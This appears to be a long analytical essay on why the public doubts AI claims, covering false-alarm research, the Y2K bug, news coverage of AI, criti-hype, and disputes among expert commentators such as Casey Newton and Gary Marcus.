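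Real forecasters face the same trade-off. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they have raised their threshold for issuing warnings, so they give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

Telling players the chance of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice, whereas changing the threshold to cut the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of freezing has not broken a promise if the night stays warm. Technology executives rarely protect themselves this way, because promising "a million robotaxis next year" attracts more attention than giving a 30% chance of them.

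The studies disagree partly because they measured different responses. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Ripberger and colleagues asked about a hypothetical warning, LeClerc and Joslyn watched people play a game, and Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories. The findings of Lim and colleagues and Trainor and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because both teams compared the official false-alarm ratio with what people said they had done. Trainor's team reached people within about a month of the event, so their memories were fresher. But the study covered only 17 events, so any other difference between those places could be mistaken for an effect of false alarms, and only 11% of the households the team tried to reach took part. Lim's team covered many more counties, but false alarms were very common in most of them, so it was difficult to tell what effect a low rate would have.

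People who perceived more false alarms had a slight tendency to act more often, perhaps because someone who goes down to the basement at every warning has more chances to notice that nothing happened.

The experiment is the best evidence that false alarms can weaken people's responses, but it found only a moderate effect, even though players learned the result of each decision. People seldom get such feedback outside the laboratory, so the effect there is probably smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures are the main reason to think it might be large.

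Broken technology promises could do more damage than false alarms. Technology companies can profit from a forecast that proves false, while the Weather Service makes no money from a false tornado warning. Lim and colleagues' respondents said they felt more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, when a warning turned out to be false, but few customers are grateful when a product doesn't work.

Lost trust can also lead people to check a claim before they reject it. In a survey by Lim and colleagues, 55% of respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting on the next warning. In Carnation, a town in Washington State where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. That delay could be fatal in a flood, but a shop owner who waits for an independent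 test of an accounting program usually loses very little.

### The year 2000 bug

All these studies count a warning as false if no disaster follows. But some warnings look false because people acted on them and prevented the disaster. The best-known example is the year 2000 computer bug. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. By most estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the warnings had been hype.

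The quiet January of 2000 was weak evidence that the Y2K bug had never posed much danger. A quiet January was perhaps 90% likely if the danger was real and engineers had repaired the important systems, and perhaps 99% likely if there had never been much danger. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so someone who had put the chance that the danger was real at 50% should have lowered it to about 48%. Mackie makes a related point about warnings in general, which is that a house never burning down does not show that its owner was wrong to insure it.

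Systems that nobody had repaired in time show more clearly that the year 2000 bug could do harm. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

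The strongest evidence that people exaggerated the danger comes from countries such as Italy, which started late, spent much less and also had few serious failures. Those countries benefited from imported software that its makers had already corrected, and some depended less on computers. Even so, their experience suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary.

Warnings about AI can be hard to judge afterwards, because if the harm doesn't happen, precautions may have prevented it. Examples include OpenAI's warning about its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's about Claude Mythos in 2026. Companies that promise benefits can't explain a failure this way. Tesla, for example, couldn't credit precautions when the million robotaxis it had promised for 2020 did not appear.

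### Whether distrust spreads

The cry-wolf studies concern one source repeatedly giving the same kind of warning. For the broken-promises argument to hold, distrust of cryptocurrency promoters and carmakers must extend to AI companies that may never have sold cryptocurrency or cars.

Some of the distrust people learned from other industries should carry over to AI. AI companies also raise money on bold forecasts, so someone who has seen such forecasts fail elsewhere has reason to think that an AI company would announce a false claim more often than she had assumed. That brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. But the failure of a blockchain venture such as TradeLens is no evidence about whether a program can do accounts, so it gives the shop owner no reason to change her initial estimate of 20%.

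Distrust sometimes spreads between companies. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated that other German carmakers lost American sales too, mainly because the scandal had hurt their shared reputation. But Volkswagen had committed fraud, and its rivals sold the same kind of product. Missing a deadline for a virtual world is less serious than fraud, and an AI company has less in common with the company that missed it.

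Many researchers who study science have argued that science would lose the public's trust once people saw that exaggerated promises about biotechnology had failed. In *Hype and Public Trust in Science*, Master and Resnik (2013) pointed out that little was known about whether this happens, and called for studies that could show cause and effect.

*Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) reports that people in wealthy democracies still express quite high trust in research as a whole, although there are pockets of distrust in which people refuse to do what scientists recommend. The distrust therefore seems to be staying contained rather than spreading. But Sobkowicz argues that damage to science's standing may build up unnoticed and end in a sudden collapse, although he accepts that the data are too fragmentary to show whether this is happening. If he is right, surveys of general trust would give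 little warning.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a broken promise about one technology makes people doubt a true claim about AI. The cry-wolf studies did not involve AI, and the experiment with videos about AI showed people exaggerated claims rather than promises that had failed.

An experiment that is fairly easy to run could test whether broken promises make people distrust only the source of a claim or doubt the technology itself. Researchers could remind half the participants of the broken promises about blockchain and robotaxis, then show everyone the same true claim about an AI system, attributing it to the company that built the system for some and to an independent tester for others. If people only distrust the source, the reminder should reduce belief in the company's version and leave belief in the tester's almost unchanged. If it reduced belief in both equally, that would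 mean people doubt the technology itself, and independent tests would do less to persuade them.

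## How news coverage passes on or questions company claims

Most people hear of a new AI system from a news story, a headline or a friend's post rather than from the company's own announcement, and by then several people have rewritten the company's claim. Rewriting can exaggerate the claim, so readers may hold the company to a promise it never made. But reporters can also question the claim, and newspapers are one of the few places where the public might learn that a company did not keep an earlier promise.

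### From a test result to a headline

Suppose the maker of a bookkeeping program tries it on one month's accounts from 200 small firms. Its staff first type in any handwritten invoices, and the program then closes 170 of the 200 sets of accounts without a mistake. The result might reach the public like this:

| Where the claim appears | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The program closed 85% of 200 test accounts without error after staff typed in handwritten invoices | Nothing yet |
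| Company announcement | Our program closes 85% of small firms' accounts without error | The typing is gone, and 200 test firms have become small firms in general |
| Press release | Our program does the work of a bookkeeper | A test score has become a job |
| News story | A company says its AI does the work of a bookkeeper, and a professor calls the result promising | The reporter has added a second opinion, from someone who has not tried the program |
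| Headline | AI can now do your books | "A company says" is gone |
| Social media post | Bookkeepers have two years left | The poster has added a forecast that nobody at the company made |

A shop owner who reads only the headline cannot tell that the claim came from the seller. She may also count the same claim more than once. In the earlier calculation, one announcement by a company with a poor record raised her belief in the program from 20% to 27%. If she read the same press release in five newspapers and treated each story as separate evidence, her belief would rise to 66%, even though she learned nothing new from the last four.

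The best measurements of this process come from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that twenty leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For example, a press release saying that wine increases the risk of cancer would count as exaggerated if the paper reported only that people who drink more wine have more cancer.

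| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the press release did | News stories containing it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Turning a correlation into a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' press releases, which scientists normally approve. Exaggerated press releases were roughly seven percentage points more likely than the others to lead to news stories, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Press releases that included a caveat about cause and effect were no less likely to get news coverage than those without one, though few included such a caveat.

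The study can't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because something in a research paper might mislead both press officers and journalists. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of press releases overstating cause and effect fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner's team publicised the problem. Exaggeration in the news did not fall significantly, though press releases and news stories remained closely linked. The drop in overstatement in press releases may have been a coincidence.

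These percentages don't apply to AI. Sumner's team could check each press release against a peer-reviewed paper, and even then needed three to four hours for each set of documents. An AI company often writes both the announcement and the technical report, and chooses which test results to publish. A reporter covering the launch the same day may have no access to the system. Exaggeration is therefore at least as likely to reach news stories, though health research can't show how often it does. The nearest AI equivalent to applying mouse results to people is treating a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) as proof that a system can do a job. If AI reporters behave like health reporters, they will seldom draw that conclusion themselves but will usually repeat it when a company has drawn it.

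Even when a news story includes caveats, many people may not see them. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites estimates that nobody clicked on 59% of the links shared on Twitter, and that Facebook users shared about 75% of news links without opening them. These figures cover links on all subjects.

Sceptical claims lose their caveats in the same way. *AI is a bubble that is going to burst*, an opinion column in the British weekly The New World, accuses the technology press of being "starstruck and unquestioning". It then repeats a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report's finding that 95% of businesses using AI had seen no return, without explaining how the researchers measured returns or which businesses they studied.

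### Who decides what AI news is about

Companies largely set the agenda for British news coverage of AI in 2018. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, including smartphones, running shoes and brain preservation. Twelve per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists often presented AI as a solution to public problems such as cancer and rarely asked whether something else might work better.

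The study's press release changed the meaning of its best-known figure. Rasmus Nielsen, a co-author of the study, later wrote that 33% of the individual sources in the coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), instead gave 33% as the share of articles that "were based on industry sources". These claims differ because an article can quote an executive without being based on what the executive said.

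In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen found little support in the research for the view of many people in the technology industry that the press is against them. He describes technologists who complain of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. But a Canadian team concluded that technology news in Canada tended to be optimistic and included very few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed thirty studies of AI coverage and found that most reported largely positive evaluations. Nearly all of this work predates the boom in generative AI.

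American newspapers were already more critical before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. More than half mentioned shortcomings in what AI could do, but only five mentioned fears of mass unemployment.

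Coverage varied greatly with whom reporters quoted. When everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% when nobody quoted had such a stake. The choice of sources may not explain the whole difference, because the subject of a story also affects whom a reporter calls. A reporter covering a launch will quote the maker, while one covering a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match will quote a lawyer. Some journalists also added criticisms of their own. As a result, 38% of New York Times articles that quoted only interested parties still emphasised drawbacks, compared with 7% of such articles in The Wall Street Journal.

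Vicsek and colleagues also looked for grandiose promises and for statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was more common than hype. The hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people developing the product. Some articles were entirely about a broken promise. In 2021, for example, The New York Times looked back at IBM's Watson, a system the company had promoted as a way to transform medicine, and concluded that "the grand visions of the past are gone".

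Such articles matter to the broken-promises argument because they gave readers of these three newspapers a chance to learn of AI's failures before ChatGPT existed. The articles alone don't show how many readers did so, or how many remembered what they read.

Coverage of AI surged after ChatGPT appeared, but how its tone changed is less clear. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies that found more emphasis on risk than before and one that found positive coverage still dominant. Most such studies examined only headlines or parts of articles, because there were too many articles to analyse in full. Both descriptions may be right, since an early study found that British headlines alternated between describing AI's promise for society and warning of imminent danger.

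News outlets also differ in which AI dangers they emphasise. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm, and right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other hostile users. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, so it represents free news sites better than it represents the newspapers that Vicsek's team studied.

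### AI news in four world regions

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026) is the largest recent comparison of tone. They searched twelve English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and September 2024. Of the 48,201 articles they found, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The rest mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident, as stories about Air India did. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 1,000 of these from each region.

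Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They varied the wording of the instructions in eight ways so that the results would not depend on a single phrasing. People who checked the keywords for 100 articles judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' most common keywords matched only loosely.

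Morals such as "skepticism", "risk", "greed" and "bias" were distinctive of North American stories about AI, while "prosperity", "progress" and "collaboration" were more typical elsewhere. The researchers called an article cautionary if its keywords included any of thirteen terms, such as "risk", "privacy" or "safety". These articles were 15 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions.

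Piper and Pearman's results suggest that North American newspapers are negative in general rather than especially worried about AI. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American comparison articles were also negative, so these newspapers were, if anything, less negative about AI than about other subjects. Once the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 points to 5.

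That evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had the models classify each story's portrayal of AI as positive, negative or neutral. This is an odd question to ask about an article that barely mentions AI, so the answers may be a poor measure of general gloom. In an article about AI, a negative portrayal and a cautionary moral are nearly the same thing, so adjusting for one was bound to shrink the difference in the other.

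The choice of newspapers may also explain part of the North American "caution". China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, and Alibaba, which develops AI models, bought the South China Morning Post in 2016. Independent reporting may seem cautious when compared with newspapers whose owners want AI to succeed.

Piper and Pearman didn't question any readers, so their study can't show that North Americans doubt AI because of what they read. A cautionary story also doesn't necessarily make readers doubt what AI can do. Someone who reads that the police are using face recognition to track protesters will probably conclude that face recognition works.

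### Alarmed coverage and "criti-hype"

An enthusiastic reporter might write in a headline about the bookkeeping program that AI will free every small business from its paperwork by 2028, while an alarmed one might write that AI will put every bookkeeper out of work by then. Both have assumed that the program works. A more useful reporter would test it on a batch of crumpled receipts.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode featuring Vinsel, introduces the idea by saying that people who predict ruin are often selling something. News stories that repeat a company's warning about its own model, as many did with GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, are likely examples of criti-hype.

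In *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) examined 55 articles that touched on ChatGPT and education in The Economist and Canada's Globe and Mail, up to May 2023, and found both admiration and fear. Of these articles, 27 focused on the overwhelming range of things AI could do, 18 on coming job losses, and 19 on vulnerability, fear or threats to human existence. Pedersen counts all of this as hype because the writers assumed AI would have an enormous impact and disagreed only about whether to welcome it.

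Criti-hype does most harm when the technology doesn't work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) cites software that supposedly detects people's emotions as an example of AI sold to do the impossible. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on the danger of mass emotional manipulation. Campaigners then persuaded legislators to turn to the harm such software was already doing. If the software wrongly marks a job applicant as dishonest, she loses out because it can't read emotions, and a warning about its power over crowds doesn't help her.

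Alarm can still be justified. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this ignores a basic rule of risk management, which is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1% chance that a program will let a criminal shut down a hospital is worth a news story, even though a 1% chance that it will misfile an invoice is not. To dismiss the hospital story, a critic would have to show that the chance is much lower than 1%, not just that nothing has happened yet or that the warning makes the company's product look impressive.

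It is also uncertain how far alarm contributes to hype. Critics have argued that talk of human extinction drew investors to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed people, which increased both investment and fear.

It is fair to accuse reporters of criti-hype if they have not checked whether a system can do what its maker fears or promises. But the accusation is not evidence about what the system can do. Readers who learn to dismiss every frightening story as advertising will sometimes dismiss a true one.

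### Experiments on readers

Counting articles cannot show whether coverage changes what readers believe, because people choose their newspapers. If readers of The Washington Post doubt AI more than readers of The Wall Street Journal, they may have doubted it before they subscribed. Experiments avoid this problem, but they are fairly rare. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that about 12% used survey experiments, while most of the rest only asked people for their views.

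*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI headlines. The three studies ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

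In experiments, headlines about threats to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe throughout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that frightening stories could still divert governments' and funders' attention, a possibility the experiments did not test.

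In the first result, alarming headlines increased belief in AI's power, as Vinsel's idea would predict. But the effect was modest, and on a ten-point scale it could not be distinguished from chance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so a higher rating might reflect a belief that AI is powerful or that people will misuse it.

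Warm descriptions of AI may raise people's estimates of its mental capacities more than sober descriptions lower them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a short video presenting language models as companions credited them with more developed thoughts and emotions than other participants did. Videos that presented the models as machines or tools changed people's attitudes but not their beliefs about the models' mental capacities. Perhaps those viewers already thought of the models as machines.

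Brief messages also do little to change whether people support developing AI. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, support was 59% among people who read a sentence about AI's benefits, 55% among those who read one about its dangers, and 58% among those who read neither. Years of news coverage could have a larger effect than a single sentence. Participants in the headline experiments also read about AI in general rather than a particular company's claim, so the results don't show whether readers discount a story more when they know it began as a press release.

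## How expert commentators shape public doubt

Reporters who want a second opinion on an AI claim usually call an expert, but prominent experts disagree widely about AI, so readers who can't follow the research have to decide which of them to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed that fear.

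### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He proposed looking at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at whether other experts agree with them.

A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections. Suppose the shop owner considering a bookkeeping program hears a computer scientist say that language models make mistakes in arithmetic. The program's maker replies that it hands all sums to an ordinary calculator. The scientist answers that the program still has to read the right number off the invoice, and the maker changes the subject. The shop owner now knows to ask how reliably the program reads invoices, even if she doesn't know how a language model works. However, technology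 executives get a lot of practice at debating, and Goldman warned that a quick and confident debater can seem to know more than he does.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so a hundred of them add nothing to his word. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures showed that more than a few eccentrics were worried. But many of them had read the same arguments, so they had not made hundreds of separate assessments.

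Credentials don't help the public decide whom to believe when Turing Award winners disagree with each other. Experts also make forecasts outside their own subject. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He knew much less about radiologists' daily work than about neural networks, and hospitals still train radiologists ten years later.

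Executives who praise AI are often raising money for it, but critics have interests too. Some sell books and newsletters about the industry's failings. Ed Zitron, who writes one of the most hostile newsletters, is also a publicist whose clients include AI companies, as Longreads (2025) noted. Readers who discount claims from interested sources therefore have reason to discount both sides.

Track records are the easiest of the five ways to judge an expert for a layperson to use. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up at the predicted time and see whether it does. People can check an AI forecast in the same way if it includes a date and a clear description of what would count as success. Many forecasts include neither, and experts choose which of their old predictions to remind people of.

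### The certainty trough

People who work closely with a technology can still be uncertain about it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how the United States made its nuclear missiles accurate, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described the engineers who designed and tested guidance systems as fairly uncertain about them. They knew, for example, that a test missile fired across the Pacific did not follow the route over the Arctic that it would take in a war.

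Officers and officials who relied on the engineers' figures were more confident than the engineers were. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred another weapon, such as bombers, were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident users form a dip in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough. He offered the curve as a rough summary of what he had heard, not as a measurement.

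An engineer might know that an AI model struggles with smudged invoices, while a sales director knows only its benchmark score. A shop owner might doubt the model as much as the engineer does, but only because they remember the hype around blockchain.

AI doesn't fit the curve perfectly. Engineers at the leading companies use models that nobody outside those companies has seen, so they may have good reason to be more confident than their customers. They can also be confident that a model is powerful but very unsure whether it is safe. Casey Newton met many people like this at a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, and their views led him to start a public argument about AI's critics.

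### Casey Newton and his critics

Newton came home struck by how much these insiders' views differed from those of the critics he read online. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he placed most of the critics in the camp that thinks AI "is fake and sucks" and sided with the insiders who think it is real and dangerous. By "real" he meant a genuine innovation that would probably support a large and profitable industry, so his definition covers both what AI can do and whether anyone will make money from it.

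As evidence that AI was real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025. He thought investors were usually right, even though they had been wrong about cryptocurrency. He also listed things AI had done in 2024, such as recreating the lost voice of a patient with ALS, a paralysing disease, and piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh.

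He accused the critics of "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers improved the technology. He feared that people who expected the AI industry to collapse would not prepare for the harm AI could do. He quoted Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day in six or seven months. Those figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

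The only critic Casey Newton discussed at length was Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who had been pointing out the failures of language models for years. Newton conceded that Marcus did not exactly say AI was fake, but thought his arguments gave academic respectability to people who did. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this was like blaming Taylor Swift because some murderers like her music.

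Marcus thought language models were overrated, unreliable and already dangerous. A system that gets facts wrong can still write propaganda, and an army can still use it to choose targets. He expected machines as capable as people to arrive eventually, though not soon and not just by making language models bigger. He also wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about progress slowing was reason to prepare immediately. He and Newton largely agreed on what governments should do.

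Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, admitted in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that he had probably said something like "fake and sucks" online while laughing at a headline. He thought Newton had mistaken such jokes for the critics' considered view. Karpf distinguished two ways a technology can fail. It can work as intended and cause trouble when everyone uses it, or it can spread into important institutions without ever working properly.

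Karpf's example was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 The New York Times reported a worry about privacy, because the microphones had picked up a loud argument in the street in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Those who raised it assumed the system could do its job. In 2024 the same newspaper reported an audit that found the system wasted New York police officers' time. Karpf thought journalists should have asked much earlier whether it worked.

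*The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (Ongweso, 2024) was the harshest of the three. Edward Ongweso Jr., a technology writer, objected that user numbers don't explain why people use a chatbot or why an employer installed it. He thought that Newton's division left out finances, politics and most of the harm AI was already doing, and that Newton was the one offering phony comfort.

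Ongweso was right about the user numbers. Popularity and spending show that people want a product and that investors expect it to make money, but Meta's spending on the metaverse did not show that the metaverse worked. Newton's list was better evidence because it described things AI had done. But Marcus pointed out that some of the systems on the list were probably not generative AI, the only kind Newton had said he was defending.

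Newton defended his two camps in a follow-up, Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. By then critics were also using his past against him. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* recalled that Newton had said he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency, because so much of his coverage had been irrelevant or about things that lost people money. This applies the broken-promises argument to a journalist and is a fair use of Goldman's track-record test. Newton's record gives readers a reason to discount his enthusiasm but not to doubt language models, though the same post also called human-level AI "little more than a sci-fi dream".

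### Who the critics are

Riley, a self-described AI sceptic who considers Marcus a friend, tried to replace the two camps with a fuller list of kinds of sceptic. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell doubt that language models can reason about new problems. Some neuroscientists and linguists doubt that fluent writing shows understanding. Writers and artists think AI imitates the products of human expression without having anything to express, and teachers fear that pupils will use it to avoid thinking. A "technical" group explains how the models work and where they fail.

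Others are mainly concerned with companies and governments. Riley placed the linguist Emily Bender among scholars who see AI as the latest tool of old forms of oppression. He placed Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in a moderate "Princeton School", whose members like some AI products and think talk of catastrophe is overblown. He put Zitron with the "neo-Luddites", who object to Silicon Valley's business model and its treatment of workers. He listed Marcus separately because Marcus belonged to so many groups.

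Riley thought only the neo-Luddites came close to the view Newton called "fake and sucks". When he asked Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron and Pivot to AI, a blog run by two neo-Luddites. Even their criticism is often about money. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the host Jon Bateman separated technical critics such as Marcus from financial critics such as Zitron, and asked whether believing there is a bubble requires believing that the technology is bad. It does not, since railways were useful even to passengers who had lost money on railway shares.

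Riley said his groups were his own impression, but they show why a newspaper reader could end up doubting AI's capabilities more than the experts do. An "AI critic" quoted in a story might be a teacher who worries because chatbots write good essays. A reader who hears only that experts are sceptical may conclude that chatbots don't work.

Critics can also lose readers by overstating their case. Willison (2023) reproduced a remark that anyone who calls AI useless loses all credibility with people who have found it useful, and damages other criticism too. That is plausible, but no one in the 2024 dispute offered evidence that any commentator had changed what the public believed.

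### How the arguments look in late 2026

Newton's best evidence against Marcus was that later models no longer made the mistakes Marcus had pointed out. Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting arithmetic wrong and GPT-3 giving absurd answers to everyday problems. When someone put the same questions to GPT-4, it got them all right.

Marcus told Newton that companies might have trained the newer models on his published examples, so that the models could answer those but would still fail on slight variations. The objection is sound, because a model's success on examples it was trained on doesn't show that it can solve similar problems. In 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that GPT-3 had trouble with whole classes of problem, including physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. In December 2024, Marcus maintained that none of these weaknesses had been even remotely solved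 in a reliable way.

Only new questions can settle whether AI models reason or rely on memory, and there are now plenty. OpenAI's model could not have proved the Unique Games Conjecture from memory, because no one had a proof for it to memorise. Marcus's claim is therefore out of date for mathematical reasoning.

His point about slight variations has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% across repeated tries and close variants of each question. However, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, not from the kinds of reasoning that Marcus and Davis had listed. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, which makes it a hard test of reliability. A shop owner should still take the result seriously, because reading invoices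 is partly a visual task.

Marcus was also wrong about the pace of progress. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he cited 18 months of modest gains, including a rise from 34.3 to 35.1 on one benchmark between two versions of Google's Gemini. He noted that the heads of Microsoft and Google had both said new breakthroughs would probably be needed. They were more credible than most, because they had seen data he hadn't and had no obvious interest in saying so. But a pause of a few months in published scores can't show whether a technology has reached its limit. In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks of about an hour roughly half the time. METR now puts that length at up to 27 hours.

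Newton was therefore right that AI would improve quickly, but wrong about what most of its critics believed. His view was a good guide for readers deciding whether to prepare for more capable AI, but Marcus's was more useful to anyone deciding whether to let a chatbot handle an important job unsupervised in 2024.

Karpf asked which wrong predictions deserve forgiveness. He noticed that people mock critics for underestimating AI but still give technologists credit when a promise comes true ten years late. His rule is that the more power was behind a wrong prediction, the less it should be forgiven. Elon Musk's talk of a new transport system, for instance, could be a way to stop a government from building a railway. The rule is sensible for deciding whom to watch but less useful for deciding what to believe, because a forecaster's power doesn't make a wrong forecast any more wrong.

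In the same post, Marcus listed warnings he had got right, including that self-driving cars would keep meeting situations nobody had planned for. He also admitted that he had been wrong about Winograd schemas, which computers mastered sooner than he had expected. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A person knows at once that "it" means the trophy, or the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Critics had thought for decades that a machine with no everyday physical experience could not understand such sentences.

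### Hubert Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early argument for doubting claims about AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him to look at the field, and he published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early successes with mercury had convinced them that they would soon be making gold.

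AI programs of the time followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like that. When a ball rolls into the road, a driver brakes because a child may follow, and ignores the ball's colour. A programmer could write a rule for balls, but would then need rules for deciding when that rule mattered, and more rules for applying those. People avoid this regress because they already sense what is relevant, which Dreyfus thought came from having a body, needs and a life among other people.

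The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right to doubt the method of building AI programs from hand-written rules. These programs did well in narrow subjects but failed outside them. A layperson relying on credentials would have wrongly sided with his opponents, who had founded the field.

Dreyfus was less successful at predicting what computers would never do. He had mocked the chess programs of the early 1960s, and in 1967 the program Mac Hack beat him. He said, with some justification, that he had only described the programs that existed. But in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he also argued that a digital computer without a body could not cope with the ambiguity of ordinary language. Language models, which have no bodies, now do this routinely.

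Dreyfus's argument against rules did not apply to neural networks, which adjust themselves to examples, so nobody has to write down what is relevant. He was more sympathetic to networks than to rules, but in the 1992 edition of his book he still doubted that a network could generalise as people do unless it had needs and a body like theirs. He explained very well why rules would fail, but mistook some of their limits for limits of computers in general.

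### Bender and Hanna, Narayanan and Kapoor

Many of today's critics focus more on who controls machines than on what machines can never do. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and that companies use it to justify taking other people's writing, monitoring workers and making their jobs worse. They see people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction as promoting the same myth.

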